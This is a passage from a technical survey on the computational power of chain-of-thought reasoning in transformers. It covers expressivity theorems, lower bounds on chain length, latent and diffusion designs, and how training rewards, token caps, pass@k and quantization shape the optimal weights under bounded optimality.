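Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer with a constant number of layers can reproduce any circuit of T logic gates by writing about T tokens, one per gate, where T may grow as any fixed power of the input length. The numbers that encode each token's position also specify the type of the next gate and which earlier values it uses. Attention fetches these values, the network applies the gate, and the result becomes the next token. For the circuit "x₂ AND NOT x₁" with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the network first writes 1 for NOT x₁ and then 1 for the AND.

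The theorem allows a different network for each input length, because the circuit for that length is built into the position numbers. It also assumes that every value has a constant number of bits and that the network's width grows as log n.

A very short chain adds almost nothing to what a network can compute. If the network writes ten binary tokens, there are only 1,024 possible chains. A circuit can work out in parallel what the network would do after each one, then select the chain that matches the tokens the network would write. For an input of length n, the number of possible chains of length log n grows only as a fixed power of n. This slow growth let Li and colleagues show that a transformer whose numbers are stored without exponents stays within TC⁰ when it writes chains of this length. TC⁰ is the class of constant-depth threshold circuits that already limits a single pass.

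They also trained small transformers on permutations of five objects. One group learned to write the arrangement after each permutation. A control group received the same arrangements as extra training targets but could not write them and read them back. Only the first group learned the task well. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, the rate expected from guessing a number from 1 to 5. Written steps also give a learner more information during training, but the control group showed that this information alone was not enough.

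Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, studied single transformers that handle inputs of every length. They write CoT(t(n)) for the yes/no problems that some transformer can solve by writing t(n) tokens, and TIME(t(n)) for those that a Turing machine can solve in time proportional to t(n). Ignoring logarithmic factors on the right, they proved

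TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²)

The proof of the left-hand side constructs a transformer that simulates one step of a Turing machine with each token. The text records the machine's steps, and the transformer uses attention to look up the entries it needs by number. For the right-hand side, a Turing machine simulates the transformer. The square appears because each new token attends to all earlier ones.

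What follows depends on how fast the number of steps grows with the input:

| Steps written | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| Proportional to log n | At most those solvable with memory proportional to log n |
| Proportional to n | All regular languages, including the permutation task, and at most the context-sensitive languages |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly P, the problems that an ordinary algorithm can solve in time limited by a fixed power of n |

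The limits on what transformers can do hold for a broad range of designs, but the constructions that show what they can do depend on more specific assumptions. These are that attention spreads equally over the tokens with the highest score and cannot look at the current token, that normalisation can act on a selected part of a layer's input, and that numbers have about log(n + t) bits. The result for P therefore shows that suitable weights exist in an idealised architecture, not that a commercial model has them or that training would find them. A fixed power of the prompt length can also be a lot of text. For a 10,000-token prompt, n² is 100 million tokens.

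Merrill and Sabharwal left open whether slightly more steps always help. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that they do once the number of steps is at least proportional to the input length. For any reasonable function r(n) ≥ n and any ε > 0, transformers can solve some problems with r(n)^(1+ε) steps that they can't solve with any constant multiple of r(n) steps. For example, they can solve strictly more problems with n^1.01 steps than with n.

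The proof first shows that transformers can solve more problems in n⁹ steps than in n steps, which follows from the inclusions above and a classical theorem that Turing machines can do more with more time. Le and colleagues then use padding, which means appending meaningless symbols to the input so that the same number of steps counts as fewer relative to the input's length. If n and n^1.01 steps were equally powerful, padding would show that n^1.01 and n^1.02 steps were too, and repeating the argument would eventually reach n⁹, contradicting the first result. The difficult part is building transformers that add the padding themselves and ignore it at the right moments.

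This theorem doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture, unlike the claim that one pass cannot compose permutations of every length. It is a good reason to count the step limit as part of the machine, since raising the limit enlarges the set of feasible behaviours. However, it doesn't show that any everyday task benefits, and because it ignores constant factors, we can't use it to predict whether doubling a cap from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens would help a particular model.

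### How few steps are enough?

Another way to study the step limit is to fix the task and ask how short the chain can be. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* for transformers in which each attention unit looks at exactly one position. They proved that for parity (whether the number of 1s is odd), the chain's length must grow at least in proportion to the string's. The obvious chain, which writes the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, is therefore within a constant factor of the shortest possible.

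This needs a proof, even though every bit matters and each unit looks at one position, because where a unit looks can depend on the whole input. For instance, one unit can test whether all the bits are 1 by looking for a 0 wherever it is, without a chain. Amiri and colleagues show that fixing a fraction of the input bits is enough to draw all the attention units to those positions, after which every value in the network depends on only a few of the remaining bits. If the chain is much shorter than the input, fixing some more bits fixes the whole chain and the answer, while many bits are still free. The network then can't be computing parity, since changing any one free bit would change the parity. They found similar limits for multiplication, the median and graph reachability, a form of graph connectivity.

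Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, restrict the flow of information in another way. Cut the text at any point. The calculation after the cut may use a summary of a fixed number of bits from the text before it, plus a fixed number of individual tokens. Under this restriction, three tasks need chains at least proportional to the size of the input:

- deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s;
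- deciding whether two numbers in a list add up with the last one to a multiple of a given number;
- graph reachability, where the size is the number of connections.

Not every hard task needs this many tokens. When the network follows a chain of pointers through a list, the number of tokens it needs grows with the number of pointers followed and doesn't depend on the length of the list.

The two models give different minimum chain lengths for parity. In Tomlinson and colleagues' model, parity needs no chain, because a single bit can record whether the text before the cut had an odd number of 1s. The minimum number of steps therefore depends on both the task and the idealised machine, and different idealisations of the same transformer can give very different minimums.

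Trained transformers behave more like the hard-attention model on this task. Amiri and colleagues report that real transformers struggle to learn parity on long strings without a chain, although suitable weights exist. According to earlier work they cite, this is because tiny changes to such weights ruin the result, while a chain makes the solution much less fragile. In their own experiments with strings of up to 500 bits, they shortened the chain by keeping only every k-th partial result, and training succeeded up to about k = 3. As with processing two permutations per pass, using fewer tokens requires more work per token.

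### Turing-completeness and the token cap

People often say that transformers with a chain of thought are Turing-complete, meaning that they can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that the theorems behind this claim put no limit on the length of the chain, so each computation can take as many steps as it needs. The theorems therefore don't apply to a transformer limited to B steps, because whatever B is, some computations take more.

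The cap also limits memory. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, each token holds 17 bits, so 32,000 tokens hold at most 544,000 bits, or 68 kilobytes. If the network simulates one Turing machine step per token, it can simulate 32,000 steps. An algorithm that takes one step to compare each pair of items in a list could then finish a list of 253 items, which has 31,878 pairs, but not a list of 254. Better-chosen weights might do more work in each pass and handle longer lists, but with any setting of the weights, the network would fail on lists beyond some length.

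Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat a run as one circuit that contains a copy of the network for each token. If a constant B caps the number of tokens, it also limits the circuit's depth, so theorems about growing numbers of steps no longer apply once n² or even n exceeds B. But the depth is far greater than that of a single pass. By their count, one pass of the smallest Gemma 3 model takes up to 4,490 consecutive operations, so 30,000 passes could take about 135 million.

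An unlimited machine would cause a further difficulty for bounded optimality, because some weight settings would never write the stop token on some inputs, and no general procedure can identify those settings. With a cap, every setting either stops by itself or reaches the cap, so V(l, M, E) always has a definite value.

### Run time depends on the weights again

In a dense network, all weight settings take equally long to complete one pass, which is why time costs dropped out of the comparison when the machine ran a single pass. With written steps, the weights determine how many passes there are. If a pass takes τ seconds, each second costs c, and the setting θ has quality q(θ) and uses K(θ) passes on average, Russell and Subramanian's Theorem 2 selects

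argmax of (q(θ) − c·τ·K(θ)) over all settings θ

Suppose a network has three possible settings of its weights. The first answers correctly 40% of the time after a single pass, the second 80% of the time after 200 passes, and the third 85% of the time after 2,000. Let τ be 0.01 seconds and c be 0.01 per second. The values are then 0.40, 0.78 and 0.65, so the second setting is best. On a chip ten times as fast, they are 0.40, 0.80 and 0.83, so the third is best. Faster hardware can thus make different weights optimal even though the architecture is the same. If c were 0.3 per second on the original chip, the first setting would be best.

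The average K(θ) doesn't show whether a network stops at the right time on each question, which is an important ability. Suppose half the questions take 100 tokens to solve, the other half take 1,000, and each token lowers the value by 0.0003. A network that always writes 100 tokens has a value of 0.5 − 0.03 = 0.47. One that always writes 1,000 has a value of 1 − 0.3 = 0.70. One that distinguishes the two kinds of question writes 550 on average and has a value of 1 − 0.165 = 0.835. Any extra tokens it needs to tell them apart also count towards K(θ).

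Metalevel rationality would require the network to make the best possible decision, after every token, about whether to continue. Bounded optimality requires only the weights that give the best results overall, given that the same weights must both solve the problem and decide when to stop.

Most of the theorems described above leave this decision out. Li and colleagues, Merrill and Sabharwal, and Le and colleagues all set the number of steps in advance as a function of the input length and read off the token at the end. The number of steps then belongs entirely to the machine. Tomlinson and colleagues include a stop token and define the difficulty of a task as

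c(n) = the minimum over correct programs of the maximum number of tokens written on any input of size n

This is close to bounded optimality where every answer must be correct and tokens are the only resource counted. It uses the worst input instead of an average, so finishing early on easy inputs makes no difference.

The best strategy also depends on what happens at the cap. If the stopping rule counts an unfinished chain as a wrong answer, a network should avoid long calculations that it may not complete. If the rule accepts the latest provisional answer in the text, it may be better to write a quick guess first and then try to improve it. The mail sorter needed several networks of different speeds to do this, but here one setting of the weights can do it.

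Written steps also make asymptotic bounded optimality easier to satisfy. When a machine ran a single pass, making it k times as fast could not improve the answer. But if the cap on tokens comes from a deadline in seconds, a faster machine can write more tokens in time. The weights that composed eight permutations one by one fail when there is time for only four tokens, but on a machine more than twice as fast they finish and answer correctly. The extra speed does not help a network that always stops after a few tokens.

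### Accuracy and length with the weights held fixed

Tomlinson and colleagues tested finished models on their three tasks. The number of reasoning tokens GPT-5.2 used grew roughly in proportion to the size of the input, and Gemini 2.5 Pro used even more. When the researchers set the reasoning budget too low, performance dropped substantially. Since the weights stayed the same, the drop measures how V(l, M, E) changes with the token cap in M.

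Such results come from running one program on a series of machines, so they don't establish how many tokens a task requires, though they fit the theorem that the number must grow in proportion to the input. The same models often used far more tokens than the theorem requires. GPT-5.2's weights may be poorly suited to short chains, and other weights in the same architecture might do well with a budget on which it fails.

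The content of the tokens also matters. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves limits on the accuracy any transformer can reach if filler or a repeat of the question replaces its chain. In experiments on tasks like composing permutations, small transformers reached perfect accuracy at every input length with a chain and fell to chance when the experimenters erased the chain. Amiri and colleagues found that chains of dots helped much less with parity than partial results did, even with many more dots than input bits.

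Filler tokens sometimes help, and adding counting tokens improved GPT-6 Astra's results on competition mathematics. Filler can help with problems limited by how much work the network can do in parallel, but not with a task that is one long sequence of dependent steps.

Counting tokens in the prompt also lowered one of Astra's scores, but this does not show that longer reasoning is harmful. A simple calculation shows how it could be. Suppose a model has reached an answer and then continues to check it. The checking turns a wrong answer into a right one with probability r, and a right answer into a wrong one with probability s. If its accuracy was a, it becomes

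a·(1 − s) + (1 − a)·r

If checking corrects a wrong answer with probability r = 0.3 and spoils a right one with probability s = 0.1, accuracy rises from 60% to 66% on a hard set of questions but falls from 90% to 84% on an easy set. Checking helps only if the initial accuracy a is below r/(r + s), which is 75% here. The same weights can do better with longer answers on one task and worse on another, and an average over both tasks could hide the effect completely.

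To test for this, an experimenter has to change the length while keeping the question and the weights the same, as Tomlinson and colleagues did with their budgets. Comparing the lengths of right and wrong answers is not a reliable test, because hard questions tend to produce both longer chains and more errors. Wrong answers could therefore be longer on average even if every extra token helped.

### Loops that pass hidden states

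A network can also take many steps by passing its internal activations from one step to the next without turning them into text. Several designs do this:

| Design | What one step passes to the next | What determines the number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | One token | The weights, through the stop token, up to the cap |
| Looped transformer, fixed repetitions | The activations at the end of a block of layers | The designer |
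| Looped transformer, learned exit | The same activations | The weights, up to a limit |
| Continuous chain of thought | The activations of the last layer | The designer or the weights, depending on the version |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | One token and the activations of the last layer | The weights, through the stop token |
| DiffusionGemma | A draft of 256 tokens and a vector for each | A fixed test of the network's predictions, up to a limit |

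For most of these designs, it is easy to calculate how many operations can run one after another. For a looped transformer, Sheffield and colleagues multiply the depth of one repetition by the number of repetitions. For a continuous chain of thought, they multiply the depth of a full pass by the number of hidden steps.

If a designer sets the number of repetitions, that number belongs to the machine, and a penalty for delay cannot affect which weight setting is optimal. An operator who can choose three or six repetitions is choosing between two machines, and the best weights for one may not be the best for the other. If a learned rule determines when the network stops, as in the 12-layer network described earlier, the maximum number of repetitions belongs to the machine and the actual number depends on the program. Sheffield and colleagues also mention designs with passes of variable length,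 and regard the greatest depth reached in practice as the most important figure to record. For bounded optimality, the average number of repetitions also matters, because it determines the average penalty for delay.

In a full-bandwidth transformer, each pass begins with a mixture of the latest token and the last layer's activations from the previous pass. Wang and colleagues calculate that a token from a vocabulary of 131,072 can carry 17 bits, while a vector of 2,000 16-bit numbers can carry 32,000. The mixing takes two extra matrix multiplications per token, less than 1% of the computation in a pass. A variant called *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) lets parts of each layer read the previous position's results from that layer and all deeper ones.

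Wang and colleagues say that the extra channel does not make the network much deeper, at least while it is writing. With or without the channel, T tokens take T consecutive passes through L layers, so the depth grows as T × L. The channel lets each pass send more information to the next. If one counts only the chains of operations that never pass through text, the full-bandwidth design is far deeper, because its activations can continue from pass to pass. That count measures how much of the calculation bypasses the text, and the total amount of sequential calculation stays the same.

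Their experiments include an unusually direct comparison of two machines running one program. They trained networks with about a billion weights, on up to 400 billion tokens, so that the same weights could run with or without the extra channel. On school mathematics and short programming tasks, the networks did better with the channel, matching ordinary transformers trained on twice as much text and, on some tasks, approaching ones trained on up to five times as much. Their reasoning was also often shorter. Wang and colleagues expected this because a network that can keep intermediate results in its activations has less need to write them out, but they call the evidence preliminary.

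A network that has never received such activations as input cannot use them, so switching the channel on cannot improve an existing model. Wang and colleagues approximated the loop during training by running several passes over each text. Networks trained with at most two passes became unstable when the loop ran for longer. Using three passes in only 3% of the training batches made them stable for at least 30 repetitions. The researchers do not know exactly why three passes are enough.

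Writing a token at each step removes small errors if the machine picks the most probable token. A network that is 60% sure of the arrangement DCAEB then writes the same token as one that is 99% sure. Activations can preserve the other possibilities, which may be useful later, but they can also preserve errors and let them grow.

Text diffusion models write by revising a whole draft rather than adding words from left to right. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google model that starts with 256 random tokens and repeatedly revises all of them at once. Each step passes on the current draft and, for every position, a vector that blends the tokens the network predicts are likely there. Later words can influence earlier ones, and the network can change a word it has already chosen, which is impossible in an ordinary chain of thought. For longer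 answers, the model completes one block of 256 tokens and starts another.

Engels and colleagues calculated upper bounds on the number of consecutive operations between points where the calculation passes through readable text. The result depends heavily on whether the intermediate drafts and vectors count as readable:

| Model | Upper bound on serial depth between readable points |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B, which writes one token at a time | 21,235 |
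| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states count as readable | 23,571 |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states count as opaque | 608,016 |

The highest figure, 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma model, assumes 48 revision steps. In practice the software usually stops after 12 to 16, once the predictions are confident and no longer changing. The two figures for DiffusionGemma are 47 steps apart, and each step adds 12,435 operations, so 12 to 16 steps would give a bound of roughly 160,000 to 210,000 operations.

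To judge what the machine can compute, one should count all the consecutive operations, whether or not readable text lies between them. This reverses the comparison. The ordinary Gemma model writes 256 tokens in 256 sequential passes, which could take up to 5.4 million operations. DiffusionGemma writes the same amount of text with at most 608,016, about a ninth as many. Neither model has to use all the depth available to it, but for a given length of text the diffusion model has less room for long sequential calculations.

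The number of revisions depends on both the machine and the program. The stopping test and the limit of 48 revisions are part of the software, so they belong to the machine. But the test is applied to the network's predictions, so weights that settle on an answer quickly pass it sooner. When computing time matters, two settings of the weights can therefore differ in value even if their answers are equally good, just as they can when they produce chains of different lengths.

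Engels and colleagues also tested how much of the information in the vectors matters. They restricted each vector to the eight most likely tokens, or to the tokens with a probability of at least 3%, and the model did as well as before on their tests of programming, mathematics and science. The weights that Google's training produced apparently make little use of the rest. Other weights might use it, since the machine would allow them to. Engels and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to models trained differently.

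## Which machine does the training score assume?

Training uses a score to select the network's weights, and software has to run the network in a particular way to calculate that score. The software may run one forward pass or thousands, on text from a dataset or text the network has just written, with or without a length limit. These choices specify a machine, even if the developer never describes them that way. The weights with the best possible score are the bounded-optimal program for that machine, with the score as the utility function and the training examples as the environments.

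### Next-token prediction

Language models start with pretraining, in which the network predicts each token of existing texts. For a text x₁, x₂, …, x_T, the loss is

Loss(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(x_(t+1) | x₁ … x_t)

where the sum runs over all positions t, and p_θ is the probability that the network with weights θ gives to the token that actually comes next. Each term scores one forward pass. The data supply the earlier text, even where the network would have written something else, so a bad prediction at one position doesn't affect the text at the next.

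In the notation of bounded optimality, the percept is the text so far, the action is a list of probabilities, and the episode ends after one action. This machine has no token cap or stopping rule. It also has no rule for choosing a token, because the training software never chooses one.

### Scoring whole answers

Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The network writes a complete answer y to a question x, and a reward R(x, y) scores the result, for instance with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training tries to maximise

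J(θ) = the average of R(x, y) over questions x and over answers y that the network writes with weights θ in at most B tokens

The machine is now the larger one that writes many tokens before it answers, so an early mistake can ruin the result.

The two scores can have very different optima on the same architecture. Suppose the lists of permutations are so long that a single pass reveals nothing about the final arrangement, and that 90% of the texts in the collection give only the answer, while 10% begin with "Steps" and write out every intermediate arrangement. The best weights for next-token prediction match these proportions, giving "Steps" a probability of 0.1 and each of the 120 arrangements a probability of 0.0075. If the software samples tokens from these probabilities, the answer is right about 11% of the time. With the best weights for J, the network always writes "Steps" and the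 answer is always right. Weights close to these might give "Steps" a probability of 0.999 and divide the rest equally among the arrangements. Their average loss on the first token is 10.5, against 4.6 for the best prediction weights.

Software that always picks the most probable token would get every list right with either setting, since 0.1 is more than 0.0075. The pretraining loss does not depend on which rule the software later uses to pick tokens.

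*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a large experiment with rewards for whole answers. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a pretrained model on questions in mathematics, programming and logic, without first showing it worked solutions. The resulting model is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. For each question it wrote 16 answers, and simple rules rewarded correct results and the required format. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares the answers to one question with each other:

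A_i = (r_i − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

It then makes answers with a positive A_i more likely and the others less likely. If four of the 16 answers score 1 and the rest score 0, A_i is 1.73 for the right answers and −0.58 for the wrong ones.

Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The answers grew steadily longer, although the reward had no term for length. A token cap with no penalty for using tokens is a fixed deadline, so by Russell and Subramanian's Theorem 1 only the quality of the answer counts, and the best weights may use as many tokens as the cap allows.

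Such a reward permits long answers but doesn't guarantee them. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) applied reinforcement learning to models that had already learned to follow instructions. Their answers became much shorter early in training and stayed short, while accuracy improved. Rewarding length directly made the answers longer but barely changed accuracy.

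The algorithm can also influence answer length. The original form of GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026, *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*). A long wrong answer therefore gets a weaker correction per token than a short one, which could make answers longer even if length doesn't help.

### Charging for tokens

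If the reward is 1 for a right answer minus c for every token, training maximises accuracy minus c times the average number of tokens. This is the fixed time penalty of Theorem 2, with tokens in place of seconds. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) shows that when each additional token helps no more than the one before, it is best to stop once another token would raise expected accuracy by less than c. For example, if accuracy after L tokens is 1 − e^(−L/1000) and c is 0.0001, the best length is about 2,300 tokens, with 90% accuracy. Doubling c reduces the best length to about 1,600 tokens and the accuracy to 80%.

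Many of the length penalties in use are not fixed time costs:

- *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a common reward of 1 − γ·length for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On a question that the network can't solve, 10,000 wasted tokens cost nothing. A fixed time cost would favour giving up at once.
- RLOO-LP, one of the methods that Nohara and colleagues tested, compares the length of each right answer with the mean and spread of the network's right answers to the same question. If all of these became twice as long, the reward would be exactly the same. Training still shortens the answers, because the shorter ones in each group earn more, but the method never sets a price for a token.
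- ALP, another method in their study, charges β·length multiplied by the network's current accuracy on the question, or by a small minimum if that is higher. The price of a token therefore rises as the network improves, whereas in Russell and Subramanian's definitions the designer sets the utility function independently of the program.

Nohara and colleagues trained three models of 1.5 to 4 billion weights with a cap of 16,000 tokens. For each model and type of task, they varied only the method and strength of length control. In many cases accuracy was highest at an intermediate answer length. The clearest example was Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, which scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per answer under a suitable ALP penalty, compared with 19.5% and more than 12,000 tokens without a penalty. The effect was milder for Qwen3-1.7B, where training without a penalty did as well as the best penalty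 or slightly better.

The result for the 4-billion-weight model is surprising if one assumes that training finds the optimal weights. The weights trained with a token penalty also work on the machine without one, and they get more of these problems right than the weights trained without it. Training without the penalty therefore did not find the best weights for its own machine, at least as measured on this test. A training score determines which weights would be optimal, but training on a different score may find weights that do better on the original one.

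The effect of a length penalty also depends on how it is spread over the answer. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a penalty on the whole answer shortened reasoning by more than 56% on average, while a fixed penalty for every reasoning step severely reduced accuracy on hard problems such as those in AIME. By Theorem 2, a high enough penalty selects weights that give up on hard problems, so the lost accuracy may come from the developer's choice of penalty rather than a failure of training.

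### Training for a budget or an unknown deadline

A developer can also state the budget in the question. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added an instruction to think for n tokens, with n drawn at random between 100 and 4,000, and used the reward

(1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 · |n − length|

The reward drops by 0.3 when an answer is a thousand tokens too long or too short. Because finishing early is also penalised, the budget doesn't work as a deadline. A second version, L1-Max, rewards only right answers and gives longer ones less, with half the full reward for an answer of exactly n tokens. In both versions the budget is part of the percept, so one setting of the weights has to do well over a range of budgets.

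The first version took 700 training steps, starting from a model with 1.5 billion weights, and L1-Max took another 120. On mathematics, the average answer length was within about 3% of the requested length. The first version scored about one percentage point below the same model trained with a 4,000-token limit but no stated budgets, and L1-Max matched that model. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) uses the first kind of reward with a few fixed targets, such as 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens, to make the task easier to learn. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) uses an exponential token penalty to control reasoning effort.

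Training also has a counterpart to the mail sorter's problem of not knowing when it will have to act. *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) cuts each chain of thought at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens. A separately trained summariser writes an answer of up to 128 tokens from each truncated chain, and the reward averages the results.

For example, suppose one network is right 90% of the time after 6,000 tokens but has no useful answer before then. Another is right 50% of the time after 2,000 tokens and 70% after 4,000 or more. With a single cap of 8,000 tokens, the first scores higher, 0.90 to 0.70. If all four cut-off points are equally likely, the second scores higher, 0.65 to 0.45.

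*Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (2026) objects that training the summariser separately prevents its learning signal from improving the reasoning. If a machine runs two sets of weights, each of its programs is a pair of sets, and training them separately may not find the best pair.

### Training for the best of k answers

Software can also ask the network the same question k times and use any answer that passes a check, such as a set of tests for a computer program. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is

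pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose one network always gives the same answer to the same question and is right on 60% of questions. Another is right 40% of the time on every question, independently on each try. With a perfect checker, their scores are:

| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same answer | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Independent tries | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.87 |

The last figure is 1 − 0.6⁴. Extra tries don't help the first network because it gives the same answer each time. If these are the only two programs, the first is bounded-optimal for k = 1 and the second for k = 2 or 4.

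The checker is as much a part of the machine as k is. Suppose the software makes up to four tries and submits the first answer the checker accepts. If the checker accepts every right answer but also a fifth of the wrong ones, the second network's score falls from 0.87 to 0.73. If it accepts half the wrong ones, the score falls to 0.57 and the first network is ahead again. Without a checker, the software could submit the most frequent of the four answers, breaking ties at random. The second network would then score 0.61 if its wrong answers were all different and 0.35 if they were all the same.

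According to *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026), Tang and colleagues were the first to propose using reinforcement learning to maximise pass@k directly. To estimate it for a question, the training software can write N answers, count the wrong ones, N_neg, and calculate the chance that a random k of the N include a right one. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) gives the formula:

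1 − C(N_neg, k) / C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of N. With eight answers, two of them right, and k = 4, the estimate is 1 − 15/70, or 0.79. The share of right answers is only 0.25.

Training for pass@k changes which questions matter most. A small increase in p raises pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times as much. With k = 4, this factor is 3.9 for a question that the network solves 1% of the time and 0.004 for one that it solves 90% of the time, so making a fairly reliable answer more reliable gains almost nothing. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) argues that training for the best answer instead of the average one keeps the answers varied, which lets the model solve more problems.

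*Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) shows how much the number of tries can matter. On five benchmarks, GRPO raised the score of Qwen3-1.7B-Base from 19.2% to 42.6% with one try, but only from 62.7% to 69.4% with 32. A new training method reached 46.6% and 73.9%. It scored highest of the three methods compared at every number of tries, so training doesn't always have to sacrifice one score for the other. These figures come from one training run per method.

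Nohara and colleagues found a similar divergence without any checker. In the settings where long answers were individually less accurate, they also varied more, but the most frequent answer to a question kept getting more accurate with length. The best length penalty would therefore be weaker for a machine that takes a vote than for one that answers once.

### Changing the token cap after training

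A developer may train for one machine and then use the weights on another. If the machines differ only in their token cap, and the input doesn't mention the cap, the effect on accuracy is easy to bound. When unfinished answers count as wrong, raising the cap can't lower accuracy, because answers that finished under the old cap don't change. The gain can't exceed the share of answers that the old cap cut off. Nohara and colleagues chose their cap so that fewer than 10% of answers would reach it at the start of training, which means that removing it then would have raised accuracy by less than ten percentage points.

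While training R1-Zero, DeepSeek raised the cap on answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200 of 10,400. Accuracy and answer length both jumped. But training continued with the new cap, so the jump doesn't show how much better the old weights would have done with the higher cap alone.

Aggarwal and Welleck tested a lower cap on a model that had been through reinforcement learning with room for 24,000 tokens, forcing it to stop after a set number. They also trained the same model further to keep within a token budget, and the resulting networks scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher at 512 and 1,024 tokens. The forced stops often interrupted the original model's reasoning, while the retrained networks had learned to reach an answer in time. The difference in scores measures how much the original weights lose because they aren't suited to the new machine, though a gentler way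 of stopping them might have reduced it.

### Rounding the weights after training

Rounding weights to fewer bits is a less straightforward change of machine, because most of the original settings don't exist in the coarser format, so the new machine runs a nearby program instead of the original.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, rounded the weights of models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. In the smallest model, the best 4-bit method lowered average accuracy by 1.4 percentage points and the best 3-bit method by 10.7. Across the study, accuracy fell up to four times as much on hard tasks as on easy ones. Answers became longer only when the rounding was severe, mainly in small models.

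Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, looked more closely at length. These are their results for Qwen3-4B on six sets of reasoning tasks, with two rounding methods called GPTQ and AWQ:

| Format and method | Average accuracy, % | Change in reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 72.5 | – |
| 4-bit, GPTQ | 71.6 | +12% |
| 4-bit, AWQ | 73.2 | +8% |
| 3-bit, GPTQ | 67.1 | +49% |
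| 3-bit, AWQ | 45.7 | +276% |

Five of the six tests had only 100 questions and the other had 30, so the small differences in accuracy at 4 bits mean little. The extra tokens matter if running time counts. On one set of tasks the 4-bit model took 292 seconds and the 16-bit model took 285, even though the 4-bit format can make generating each token 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast.

Such losses don't show how well the best program in the coarser format performs. *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?* (2026) compared rounding after training with further training that accounts for the rounding. With 2-bit weights, Qwen3-4B solved 4.8% of the problems in MATH-500 after ordinary rounding and 78.3% after the additional training. The machine was the same both times, so most of the apparent damage from 2-bit weights came from a poor choice of program. Lian and colleagues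 found a smaller improvement at 3 bits. Additional training gave 68% accuracy with about 9,500 tokens per answer, while their best rounding without it gave 65% with 12,000.

### Changing the inputs instead

A network can also do worse after training because its inputs have changed. This is a change in E that leaves M and the weights the same. For example, the game-playing network fell from 90% to 26% when experimenters permuted the colours.

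*Bits or permutations?* (2026) compares both kinds of change in small language models that answer multiple-choice questions. Rounding the weights to 6 bits caused no measurable loss of accuracy. Changing the order of the options had a large effect even with 16-bit weights. The model with 0.6 billion weights changed its answer on 77% of the questions under at least one of eight orders, and the model with 1.7 billion weights did so on 55%.

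The experimenters also averaged the results over four input orders, which raised the smaller model's accuracy by 5.3 percentage points at 16 bits and by 12.6 at 4 bits. This is a change of machine, even though it works by reordering the inputs, because the software now runs four passes for every question and combines the results. To separate the effect of changing the machine from that of changing the input, an experimenter has to give both machines the same questions in the same form.

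### What the 1995 learning theorem guarantees

Russell and Subramanian's Theorem 7 gives conditions under which a learned program is provably close to optimal. The machine M runs a sequence of decision procedures, as the mail sorter does. The procedures come from a language J and have run times from 1 to t_M. A learning algorithm produces one procedure for each run time and estimates its quality from examples. A second algorithm arranges the procedures into the sequence l with the highest estimated value. Under a fixed deadline, a fixed time cost or a random deadline,

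V(l_opt, M, E) − V(l, M, E) ≤ ε + 2ε_q

with probability greater than 1 − m(δ + δ_q). Here ε limits how far each learned procedure falls short of the best one in J with the same run time, and ε_q limits the error in each quality estimate. The probabilities that these limits fail are at most δ and δ_q, and m is the number of procedures in l_opt. If ε is 0.03, ε_q is 0.01, both probabilities are 0.01 and m is 3, the learned program is within 0.05 of the optimum with a probability above 94%.

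The proof first replaces each procedure in l_opt with the learned one of the same run time. The value of a sequence is a weighted average of qualities, so the replacement lowers it by at most ε. The second algorithm may choose another sequence, but only if that sequence's estimated value is at least as high as this one's. Each estimate can be off by at most ε_q, so this choice lowers the true value by at most another 2ε_q.

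The theorem assumes a learner that reliably comes within ε of the best procedure in J. Such learners exist for some languages, but gradient descent on a neural network has no general guarantee of this kind. Russell and Subramanian also assume that the run times and the distribution of deadlines are known.

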